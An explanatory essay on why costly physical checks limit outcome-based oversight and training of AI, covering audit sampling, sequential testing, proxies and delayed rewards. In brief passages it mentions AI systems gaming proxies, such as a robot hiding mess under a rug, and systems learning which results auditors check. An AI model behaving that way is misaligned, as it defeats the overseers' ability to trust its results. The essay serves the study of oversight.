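# The cost of checking physical results as a limit on outcome-based oversight of AI

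## Outcome-based oversight and what a physical check costs

Outcome-based oversight means rewarding, approving or correcting an artificial intelligence (AI) system according to its results, regardless of how it reached them. A software company can run a program that a model has written and reward the model if the program works. This test takes seconds and costs almost nothing. A water utility that lets a model plan its repairs can judge the model by whether the pipes still leak, but it may have to dig up a street to find out. If nobody pays for the digging, the result remains unknown and the model goes on working under a weaker form of supervision.

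The *outcome* is the state of the world the overseer cares about, such as a protein that binds to its target or a parcel that arrived intact. People easily confuse it with the action meant to produce it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, gives the example of a robot told to wash a cup. The robot can complete its motions and still leave the cup dirty, so the overseer has to check separately whether the cup is clean.

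A *physical check* is a measurement in the world that establishes the outcome, such as an assay, a recount or an excavation. Its *verification cost* is everything it uses up or damages, including money, labour, materials, machine time and waiting time. A *proxy* is a cheaper signal that stands in for the outcome, such as a photograph, a sensor reading, a model's score or the system's own report that it has finished. A *false pass* occurs when a proxy indicates success but the outcome is a failure. *Reward* is the number that training pushes a system to increase. It can come from a physical check or a proxy, and the training procedure treats both alike. In an *audit*, the overseer physically checks a chosen part of the results and uses those checks to judge the rest.

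The alternative to judging outcomes is judging the work itself. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the two for AI systems that operate a computer. Its outcome reward is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and its process reward is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the system carried out each part. An overseer who confuses them may credit visible effort that left the user with nothing, or penalise a system for events outside its control. On a computer, the same screenshots often provide evidence for both. In physical work, the log of steps is usually free but checking the outcome is expensive, so process evidence ends up serving as a proxy for results.

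### Training, evaluation and supervision

Overseers use outcomes at three points in the life of an AI system, and they need very different numbers of them at each. In training by reinforcement learning, the system makes a great many attempts and shifts towards whatever earned reward, so it needs an enormous number of fresh results. Evaluation before deployment needs fewer. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) compared seven robot control models, known in the field as policies, on twelve tasks using cheap mechanical arms. It ran about 30 attempts for each pairing of policy and task, 2,518 in all. That is a lot for robotics, where cost limits many studies to a few dozen trials on one robot. Supervision in use has no set end, because the system keeps producing results for as long as it works.

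Errors in the check also do different damage at each stage. A false pass in training teaches the system to repeat the failure. In evaluation, it inflates a score, which may lead somebody to deploy a worse system. In use, it leaves a fault unrepaired, such as a leaking pipe in the ground.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), predicts that human oversight will remain too expensive to apply to every action in training, and even more so in deployment. It describes using a cheaper AI judge instead, as a *reward model* (a trained model that produces the reward) during training and as a monitor afterwards. The plan says such judges will be less accurate than human oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. Physical work adds a problem that a stronger judge would not solve, because a judge can only assess evidence that somebody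 has collected.

### Why a proof is easier to check than a pipe

A computer can check a formal proof without any physical work. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the processor running the model produced a proof step in milliseconds and then waited seconds for the proof kernel, the program that tests each step against the rules of logic. No such program exists for a new alloy, which somebody must cast before anyone can test it, or for a buried pipe. DC Water's *Lead Free DC*, the Washington water utility's account of its lead-pipe programme, describes crews digging test pits just to see what a pipe is made of.

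*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) defines a good verifier as sound (the claims it accepts are true), cheap (checking a candidate takes far fewer resources than producing one) and robust under optimisation (a system training against it cannot learn to collect reward for false claims). The paper argues that only proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games meet this standard today, and that human raters, reward models and AI judges all fail when training or selection favours high scores strongly enough. This slightly overstates the case for program execution, since a program can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing. Among physical checks, a good assay is mostly sound and hard to fool, and an open trench more so, but neither is cheap compared with producing the design or repair plan it tests.

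In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses the same observation to predict that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Wei names five conditions.

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
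- Continuous reward: the checker can rank solutions by degree, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Physical tasks often have an objectively true answer, such as whether a pipe leaks, though a utility and a homeowner may well disagree about whether a driveway is back in its former condition. Many also offer a continuous reward, such as a leak rate or the strength with which a protein binds. They fail most plainly on speed. The number of results that can be checked at once varies, since an automated laboratory can test hundreds of proteins side by side, while every excavation needs its own crew. Noise varies too, and more of it comes from the measurement than newcomers tend to expect.

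Wei's main evidence for the "law" is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks were easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark lacking the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few hard-to-verify tasks that could have counted against the claim. Robots offer a suggestive comparison. The best policy in *ArmnetBench v0.1* succeeded in 47.6% of its attempts at jobs such as folding a tea towel, and no policy ever pushed a cable into its clip. Slow feedback could explain these results, but so could the fact that each policy had seen only 50 demonstrations per task. Wei's narrower point, that fast iteration lets a system take many learning steps with a clear signal in each, seems safer. Wei credits this for progress being faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

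Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or software tests. For physical tasks, the equivalent is fitting a meter before a repair or building cameras into a robot station. Each later check then costs less, but someone has to pay for the equipment first.

### The objective that costs too much to evaluate

The concern is about as old as the modern literature on AI safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) classified accidents by cause. One category was objectives "too expensive to evaluate frequently", a problem they named *scalable oversight*. Their example is an office-cleaning robot. Its owner wants a room that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training relies on simpler checks, such as whether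 any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot should also throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. Asking the staff whether anything is missing would test this, but that can only be done occasionally.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed combining a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent readings of a proxy. In *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, the system sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, but the overseer judges it on all of them. One suggested experiment was to show the reward in a random 10% of episodes and see whether the system learns nearly as fast as with full information. The arrangement was also meant to encourage honesty. If a robot sweeps the mess under the rug, the owner's pleased reaction no longer tracks the true reward, and the robot loses a useful signal to learn from. This can encourage honesty only if the true evaluation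 is reliable and the robot gains more from a trustworthy proxy than from a corrupted one.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" later changed. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), lists two sources of trouble, that frequent human evaluation is expensive and that complex behaviour is hard to judge. These call for different remedies. Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the people or the assistant alone, which is encouraging where the obstacle is understanding. But an engineer who wants to know whether a buried joint is tight already understands the question and needs to inspect the joint, which a conversation can't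 do. Physical checks therefore belong to the 2016 version of the problem, in which evaluation is expensive.

### What goes into the cost

Some of the cost of a physical check comes before the first result. A robot station like the one in *ArmnetBench v0.1* needs about $359 of parts with one arm and $477 with two. For DC Water, roadwork permits cost an estimated $14,000 per block. In protein testing, the laboratory must first obtain the target that the designs are meant to stick to. In *How to Design Antibodies*, the computational biologist Brian Naughton estimates that this costs a few hundred dollars. If the designer also wants to know whether the design sticks to things it should not, he puts the cost of each further protein at $300 to $1,000. Set-up costs are spread over many checks, so the first result can cost far more than the hundredth.

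Running more trials mostly does not reduce the labour needed for each one. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which moves robot evaluation into simulation, added up the time operators of real robots spend running the hardware, placing and resetting objects, monitoring, and recording successes. The total grew roughly in line with the number of trials. Estimates of the time per trial depend heavily on which tasks are counted. In *ScaleEvals*, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA put active human work in conventional testing at four hours per 100 trials, or nearly two and a half minutes each. *ArmnetBench v0.1* gives about ten seconds, but that estimate was made after the event, covers only resetting and scoring, and leaves out the time operators spent watching three stations at once. Such omissions are the first thing to look for when using published figures to budget for checks.

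Machine time has to be counted separately, because a robot under test is not doing other work. Sandhu and colleagues ran 14.8 conventional trials an hour at each station. The 180 trials in *RoboDojo* (2026) took 202 minutes including resets, a little over a minute each, thanks in part to a standard procedure for resetting the scene.

A budget for physical checks should list resets separately, because removing them changes what the check measures. *ScaleEvals* starts each trial with the objects wherever the last one left them, while one AI model invents the next task and another grades the video. Throughput rose to 23 trials an hour, and human work fell to five minutes per 100 trials. But the testers gave up control over the starting position, and they describe the method as a complement to controlled tests of how a robot copes with new starting positions. Manual resets can also go wrong.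 *ArmnetBench v0.1* had to discard two trials because of faulty resets.

Waiting for a result can take longer than all the active work combined. Naughton's protein results come back in a few weeks. Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which takes a sentence to propose but years to test on a population. Until the result arrives, the overseer must either hold the system back or let it continue without the answer.

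Some checks also damage or use up what they examine. Opening a sealed package to inspect it breaks the seal. At DC Water, paving, landscaping and other restoration make up 40% of the cost of replacing a pipe, and a pit dug only to inspect a pipe also has to be filled. Gradual wear is easier to miss than this kind of damage. An eye-drops carton and some Velcro deteriorated over the *ArmnetBench* trials, so later policies may have faced a somewhat different task from earlier ones.

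The measurement itself can also be wrong. Adaptyv, a company that tests protein designs in an automated laboratory, builds DNA for each design, makes the protein from it without living cells, and measures binding at five concentrations, in duplicate. Even so, in the campaign behind Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Adaptyv excluded one target because of poor measurements, probably because the target protein was clumping together. Automatic graders also make mistakes. The one in *ScaleEvals* agreed with human graders on 90.7% of 1,454 yes-or-no judgements, and its mistakes tended to be false passes when the camera could not show depth or contact clearly. Repeating a measurement reduces random error, but it adds to the other costs and doesn't correct errors caused by a badly aimed camera.

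Even a quick check takes a lot of labor when repeated across many items. RFID Journal's *100 Million Reasons Why Retailers Should Use RFID* cites time-and-motion studies by Auburn University in which shop staff scanned about 650 barcodes an hour. At that rate, counting 100 million items takes roughly 154,000 hours.

| Physical check | Price or duration | Not in the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
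| Laboratory assay of one protein design | $119–215 | Weeks of waiting; the target protein | Naughton |
| Robot trial with manual reset and grading | About 4 minutes at the station | The robot and its upkeep | Sandhu and colleagues |
| Stock count by barcode | About 5.5 seconds per item | Tracing the cause of a discrepancy | RFID Journal |
| Excavation to identify one pipe | $1,050–1,900 (2024) | Disturbance to residents and traffic | DC Water |

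### When a check is worth its price

A check earns its cost only by changing what somebody does. Let *p* be the chance that the result changes the decision, *L* the loss avoided when it does, and *C* the verification cost. The check is worth buying when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose an AI system directs a utility's pipe repairs, and digging down to inspect one costs $1,500. All figures in this example are assumed. If 4% of repairs have failed and an inspection catches 90% of failures, the chance that an inspection finds a failure, *p*, is 0.04 × 0.9, or 3.6%. If a missed failure costs $20,000 more than one caught early, the inspection is worth 0.036 × $20,000 = $720. That is less than half its cost, so the utility should not dig. Under a busy road, where a missed failure might cost $100,000 more, the same inspection is worth $3,600 and the utility should dig. The inspection breaks even when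 a missed failure costs about $42,000 more than one caught early.

False alarms reduce the value of inspection. If inspectors condemn 2% of sound repairs and each needless repeat costs $5,000, the expected waste is 0.96 × 0.02 × $5,000, or $96 per inspection. That is too little to change either decision here, but the waste from a noisier instrument could.

People sometimes misapply the rule by treating *p* as the chance of failure, when it is the chance that the result changes a decision. If the utility would leave a failed repair alone until the next scheduled dig, inspecting it is worth nothing. The same is true of a perfect measurement that arrives after the decision. A check can also reveal faults that extend beyond the item inspected, which is the reason for audits. Suppose, again with assumed figures, that 20 inspections cost $30,000 and have a 10% chance of exposing a fault in the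 system's general method that would otherwise cost $600,000 over the year. The batch has an expected value of $60,000, even though no single inspection was worth its cost in the earlier calculation.

Estimating *p* is also circular, because it requires a failure rate, and the only trustworthy source of a failure rate is earlier physical checks. A new system has had no checks, so the overseer has to rely on a guess for the first few.

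### Cheap ideas and slow validation

AI has lowered the cost of producing ideas far more than the cost of checking them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes AI agents making hypotheses and candidate solutions abundant and relatively cheap, while tests of them remain physical, slow and costly. The essay makes exceptions for mathematics and computer science, since a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A promising catalyst still has to be tested in a laboratory. Automated laboratories help in some fields, but they are expensive and at an early stage, and they don't make cells grow faster.

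Two of the essay's cases show that it takes laboratory work to know which of an AI's suggestions are right. The microbiologist José Penadés gave Co-Scientist, an AI agent, a problem that looked unsolved, and within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The top one matched what Penadés's team had spent most of a decade working to prove. Penadés could recognise it at once because the laboratory had already done the work. Anyone else would have had five plausible explanations and no way to tell which was right. Gary Peltz at Stanford was looking for existing drugs to treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's showed any benefit, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. The agent did better than the expert, but it still took the assay to find out which of its three picks fell short.

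Google DeepMind builds these agents and is asking governments to fund more laboratory capacity, so it stands to gain if the diagnosis is accepted. Survey evidence supports the diagnosis, though it comes partly from the same company. Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have included too many heavy users of AI.

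By Naughton's prices, generating 100 trial designs for a protein costs about $10, or ten cents each, and testing a design costs more than a thousand times as much as generating it. A full run produces some 50,000 designs for $3,000 to $6,000 of computing, but testing them all would cost nearly $6 million at the lowest listed price. In Naughton's worked budget, the laboratory makes and tests only the 50 designs with the best scores.

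## Deciding how many results to check, and which

An overseer can judge thousands of results by physically checking a sample of a few hundred, provided the results do not depend on whether they are checked. For example, a protein binds or fails to bind whether or not a laboratory tests it. This assumption fails when a system can learn which of its results the overseer checks, and such a system needs a different kind of audit. When the assumption holds, the overseer can calculate in advance how many results to check, based mostly on how rare a failure they want to rule out.

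### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a system's results fail independently of one another at a rate *p*. A randomly chosen result is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The overseer chooses *b*, the chance they will accept of seeing no failures when the failure rate really is *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to *b* and taking logarithms gives

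*n* = ln(*b*) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole check. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, *b* is 0.05 and *n* is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 299 checks after rounding. At $500 a check, that costs $149,500. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 2,995 checks and costs about $1.5 million.

Raising the confidence level adds fewer checks than ruling out rarer failures. At the 1% failure level, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the total to 459 checks, about 50% more, whereas ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many checks. If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, a sample of the size required for 95% confidence would contain no failures at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a particular system that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the overseer had reason to believe beforehand.

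The *rule of three* is a mental shortcut for the same calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. This means that *n* checks without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*. A robot that completes 30 trials without a mistake may still fail one time in ten.

An overseer should compare the cost of a stricter limit on the failure rate with the losses it could prevent. If each failure costs $1,000, the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% failure rate is worth $9 per result. The extra checks needed to rule out a 0.1% rate cost about $1.35 million, so they cannot pay for themselves until the system has produced about 150,000 results, even if their outcome is certain to change what the overseer does.

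Batch size has little effect on how many checks are needed. A batch of 1,000 results with ten failures in it needs 258 checks instead of 299, and for a batch of 100,000 the saving disappears. Whether the results are independent matters more. Gao and colleagues warn that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Parcels that travelled in the same van may be correlated too. If an auditor checks ten parcels from each of 30 vans, and the correlation between parcels in a van is 0.1, the 300 checks carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. Checking one parcel from each of 300 vans would avoid this loss but require more travelling.

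### Deaths and driverless miles

For very rare failures, the formula requires more tests than anyone can run. In the standard example, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND examined in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, which describes the work. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. The most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock's report, *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles.

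Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the target of 275 million. The company still considers this too few to test for a difference in deaths. Reaching 275 million would not be enough by itself, because that target applies only to a record with no deaths. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles.

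The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way it is used changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini making this point. Waymo's total combines many software and hardware releases. The company correctly argues that splitting the total would reduce statistical power, but the pooled rate describes the fleet's history better than it describes the latest version. Overseers of any regularly updated AI system face the same choice between pooling results across versions and relying on fewer results from the current one.

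More frequent outcomes can be tested over fewer miles. Human drivers on comparable streets have 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause serious injury or death, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to rule out that rate. Waymo reports 95% fewer of these crashes than the human benchmark, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. For crashes causing any reported injury, its rate is 0.67 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. That benchmark is adjusted upward because 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the adjustment accounts for little of it. But serious injuries are a good proxy for deaths only if driverless cars reduce both to a similar degree.

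A separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the comparison used 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles and 222 billion miles of human driving. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of driverless crashes, so more human miles would barely reduce it. Chance variation in a count of 64 puts the driverless rate between roughly 1.0 and 1.6 crashes per million miles, still far below the human rate of 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive reports from the study.

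Pooling the cities' results hid large differences between them. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the cars did not use freeways during the study period and often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. On the empty cars, Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell, by 82%.

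Even with the crash reports available, the researchers had to read the incident descriptions of 736 crashes by hand. They judged 22% of the crashes likely to be reportable. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. Similarly, an overseer who hears about every failure cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing how many results the system produced.

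### Choosing which results to check

Simple random sampling gives every result the same audit rate, meaning the same probability of a physical check. It assumes very little: the overseer needs a complete list of results and must check the ones the draw selects. Replacing an awkward case with an easy one spoils the sample, as when a utility digs only where the road is cheap to open. If a share *q* of the *n* checked results fail, the 95% margin of error is about

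1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*).

Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many checks. The approximation is unreliable when *q* is close to 0 or 1, and Gao and colleagues recommend Wilson or exact Clopper–Pearson intervals in those cases. These intervals matter for systems that rarely fail, because the formula gives a margin of zero when a sample contains no failures.

*Stratified sampling* divides the results into groups and draws a sample from each. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 deliveries go to houses, where 2% fail, and 1,000 go to blocks of flats, where 20% fail. A simple random sample of 300 estimates the overall failure rate of 3.8% to within about 2.2 points. Checking 228 houses and 72 flats instead, and weighting each group by its share of all deliveries, reduces the margin to 1.9 points. With this split, 226 checks would give the same margin as 300 random ones. Choosing the split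 requires knowing roughly how the groups' failure rates differ. Splitting the sample in proportion to the number of deliveries doesn't require this, but would save only 8% of the checks.

In *risk-weighted sampling*, the overseer sets each result's audit rate according to how likely it is to have failed or how serious a failure would be. This suits an overseer who wants to find and repair failures as well as count them. The overseer can still estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each checked result by one divided by its audit rate. If the audit rate is 20% for deliveries to flats and 1% for deliveries to houses, each failure found at a flat counts as five and each failure found at a house counts as a hundred.

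A bad risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because the weights correct for the score's effect on which results get checked. The weights can't correct for results that have no chance of being checked, so an overseer who never checks the results that look safest learns nothing about failures among them, however many others they check. Reporting the raw failure rate among suspicious cases as the rate for the whole system can make a sound system look terrible.

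Manufacturers often need only to decide whether to accept a batch. In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector checks *n* items and accepts the batch if no more than a set number fail. The 299-check rule is a plan that allows no failures, so it often rejects good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would be rejected 78% of the time. Allowing one or two failures would reject fewer good systems, but it takes more checks to give the same protection against accepting bad ones.

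| Checks | Failures allowed | Cost at $500 each | Accepted if 0.1% fail | Accepted if 0.5% fail | Accepted if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | $149,500 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | $236,500 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | $314,000 | 97% | 39% | 5% |

The method assumes that one process produced the whole batch under stable conditions. In a factory, a batch may be one machine's output for a day. For an AI system, a reasonable batch is the work of one version on one kind of task, so checking must start again after an update. The overseer should also decide beforehand what to do with a rejected batch. A factory can inspect every item and keep the good ones, but an overseer can rarely afford to do that when each check requires an excavation.

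### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A fixed plan can require hundreds of checks even when the first fifty have already shown that a system is bad. In *sequential sampling*, the inspector reviews the evidence after each result and stops once it is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version, which compares two hypotheses, such as a good failure rate of 0.1% and a bad one of 1%. The inspector tracks how likely the results are under the bad rate relative to the good rate, starting with a ratio of 1. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 10, because failures are ten times likelier under the bad rate, and each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. With a 5% target for both the chance of rejecting a good system and the chance of accepting a bad one, the inspector rejects the system if the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it if the ratio falls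 to 1/19.

Under these rules, 326 successes in a row lead to acceptance. One failure postpones acceptance by about 255 checks, and a second failure within the first 185 checks leads to rejection. On average the test takes about 410 checks if the system is good and 250 if it is bad, compared with 628 for the comparable fixed plan in the table. It can run longer than the fixed plan when the evidence is mixed, so the budget needs to include a maximum number of checks. The test also depends on results arriving quickly. If an assay takes three weeks, checking proteins one by one would take years, so the laboratory has to test them in groups and decide after each group.

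Robotics researchers have adopted sequential testing because their samples are so small. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a robot policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 independent trials of each, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both policies would take 48 hours at the 14.8 trials an hour that Sandhu and colleagues recorded at a conventional station. ArmnetBench v0.1 ran roughly 30 trials of each policy on each task, which gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points around a success rate of 60%.

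If an evaluator runs a few trials, tests for a difference, and runs more if none appears, an ordinary test becomes more likely to give a false finding, because each repeated test is another occasion when chance variation could be mistaken for improvement. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a test called STEP that accounts for repeated testing. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate, and STEP spreads that error allowance evenly over the trials. After each pair of trials, STEP uses the two success counts to determine whether to stop.

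Sequential tests such as STEP save trials mostly when the policies differ a lot. In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of its 50 trials and the other in 92%, and STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each to tell them apart. Over three simulated tasks, it used 392 trials per policy, while two rival sequential tests used 554 and 578. But when a robot had to put a carrot on a plate, the success rates after 100 trials of each policy were 68% and 76%, too close for any of the methods to decide. If those were the true rates, the evaluators would have had to allow up to 500 trials per policy.

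N-SCORE, a newer test described in *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), gets more information from each trial by counting partial success. The evidence score starts at 1, and the evaluator runs the old and new policies in pairs. Each pair multiplies the score by 1 + ξ(*r*₁ − *r*₀), where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the new and old policies' results between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake that the method adjusts as it goes. If the new policy is no better, the score does not tend to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the score after every pair and stop when it reaches 20. With a constant stake of 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which the new policy fully succeeds and the old one completely fails would be enough.

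On data that included over 4,500 physical trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed batches and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. Part of the gain comes from giving credit for partial progress. This suits a developer choosing between designs, because a robot that completes 90% of a task is better engineered than one that never moves. But an overseer who cares whether parcels arrive still has to count completed deliveries.

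Comparing more policies creates more chances for error. Seven policies make 21 pairs, and the usual Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among all of them, so each pair needs much stronger evidence. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes a pair's share of the permitted error to the remaining pairs once that pair is settled, and directs new trials to the comparisons where they are likely to help most. On four policies from RoboArena, a shared robot benchmark, this took about half as many trials as Bonferroni. On artificial data where both methods completed the ranking, the reduction was 8% for five policies and 37% for ten.

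AnyRank also leaves policies tied when there is not enough evidence to rank them. After 5,106 RoboArena trials of seven policies, it could not order the top five. The benchmark's own leaderboard method ranked all seven, but parts of that ranking changed as more data came in.

### Adding a proxy to the audit

The overseer usually has a proxy reading for every result and a physical check for only a few. An average of the proxy readings is precise but may be badly wrong, and an average of the checks alone ignores thousands of readings. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. Its estimate is the average proxy reading over all results plus the average error in a random sample of checked results, where the error is the true result minus the proxy reading. The method needs no assumption about how good the proxy is, because the checked sample is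 used to measure the proxy's bias and remove it.

Suppose a model examines doorstep photographs of 10,000 deliveries and passes 96% of them. Auditors contact the recipients of 200 deliveries chosen at random. They find 8 false passes, where the parcel had not arrived intact, and 2 false fails, where it had. The average error is (2 − 8)/200, or −3 percentage points, so the estimated success rate is 93%.

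The margin of error depends on how much the errors vary. Eight errors of −1, two of +1 and 190 zeros have a variance of about 0.049. Dividing by 200, adding a tiny amount for the 10,000 proxy readings, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.1 points. If the audited sample has the same proxy pass rate as the whole, 186 of its 200 deliveries succeeded, and the audits alone give 93% plus or minus 3.5 points. Without the proxy, the auditors would have had to check about 261 deliveries to reach a margin of 3.1 points, so the 10,000 photographs saved them about 61 checks.

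The proxy saves few checks even though it is right 95% of the time. A rule that passed every delivery without looking at it would be right 93% of the time. The sample contains 14 failed deliveries and the proxy made 10 mistakes, so estimating the failure rate by correcting for the proxy's mistakes is almost as uncertain as counting the failures directly. When a system rarely fails, a proxy's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many checks it can save.

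The overseer can do slightly better by giving the proxy less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out a version that multiplies every proxy reading by a number λ, both in the overall average and in the correction. The estimate remains unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. With a very large number of proxy readings, the variance per audited case is

σ²(truth) − 2λ·cov(truth, proxy) + λ²·σ²(proxy).

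The best λ reduces this to σ²(truth) × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and truth, so the proxy can save at most a share of about ρ² of the checks. In the delivery example ρ is 0.54, so the saving can be no more than 30%, and the margin can be no smaller than about 3.0 points. Halving the number of checks requires a correlation of 0.71, and saving nine in ten requires 0.95.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robot simulators in a system called SureSim, which they tested on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. For one policy, they used 60 real objects, each in five starting positions, plus a simulated copy of each case and up to 700 more simulated objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and SureSim saved over 25% of the physical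 evaluations. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. Both savings are well below ρ², probably because SureSim gives the simulator full weight and uses cautious intervals that hold for small samples.

The same simulator became useless for the second policy when the researchers dropped one difficult starting position from the test. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator could predict that the difficult position would cause trouble, but not which of the easier attempts would fail. A proxy's value therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the proxy itself, and a correlation measured across easy and hard jobs together may not hold among the easy ones.

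More simulation could not make up for too few physical trials. With the second policy, SureSim gained little from further simulations after about the first 500 extra ones, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired cases that measured the simulator's error. Those paired cases also have to be representative of the cases that are only simulated. SureSim drew its extra simulated objects from a separate online collection and filtered them to resemble the real ones, so its guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. A delivery company can meet this condition more easily by choosing its audits at random from the same list of deliveries that the proxy scored. It must also keep the audited deliveries out of the proxy's training data, or the proxy will seem more accurate on them than it is on other deliveries.

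A proxy can instead help to choose which results to check. This is safer but may save even less. AnyRank accepts simulated results as a prior, a starting guess about which policies are easiest to tell apart. In a towel-folding comparison where the simulated ranking correlated with the real one at 0.89, the prior cut the number of physical trials only from 204 to 195. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists versions of the method for stratified and unequal sampling, which let an overseer check suspicious cases more often and still use the proxy in the estimate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning the size of the audit.

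The usual formula can give too narrow a margin of error when the audit finds hardly any errors. If 200 audits turn up no disagreement with the proxy, the formula gives a correction of zero and a margin of a fraction of a percentage point. By the rule of three, false passes could still make up as much as 1.5% of all deliveries. If the proxy passed 99.5% of deliveries, there could be three times as many false passes as failures it flagged.

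## Deciding what an AI system can be rewarded for

An overseer can estimate a failure rate from a few hundred physical checks, but training by reinforcement learning may need many thousands of rewards, each of which costs money. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 rewards. If a computer can produce each one for a tenth of a cent, for instance by running a short program, they cost $100 in total. If each one requires a $200 laboratory assay, they cost $20 million, and a budget of $100,000 would buy only 500. These prices are assumptions, though $200 falls within Naughton's range for testing one protein design.

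### Delay, noise and blame

Training usually runs in rounds. In each round, the system makes a batch of attempts, and the training procedure uses the rewards to adjust the system before the next round begins. If each batch of assays took three weeks, 100 rounds of 1,000 attempts would take nearly six years. Ten rounds of 10,000 would take 30 weeks, but the system could change its approach only ten times.

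*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) proposes that an AI doing biomedical research keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. Training on results that arrive late requires the same kind of record, because developers can't use a reward unless they can match it to an attempt.

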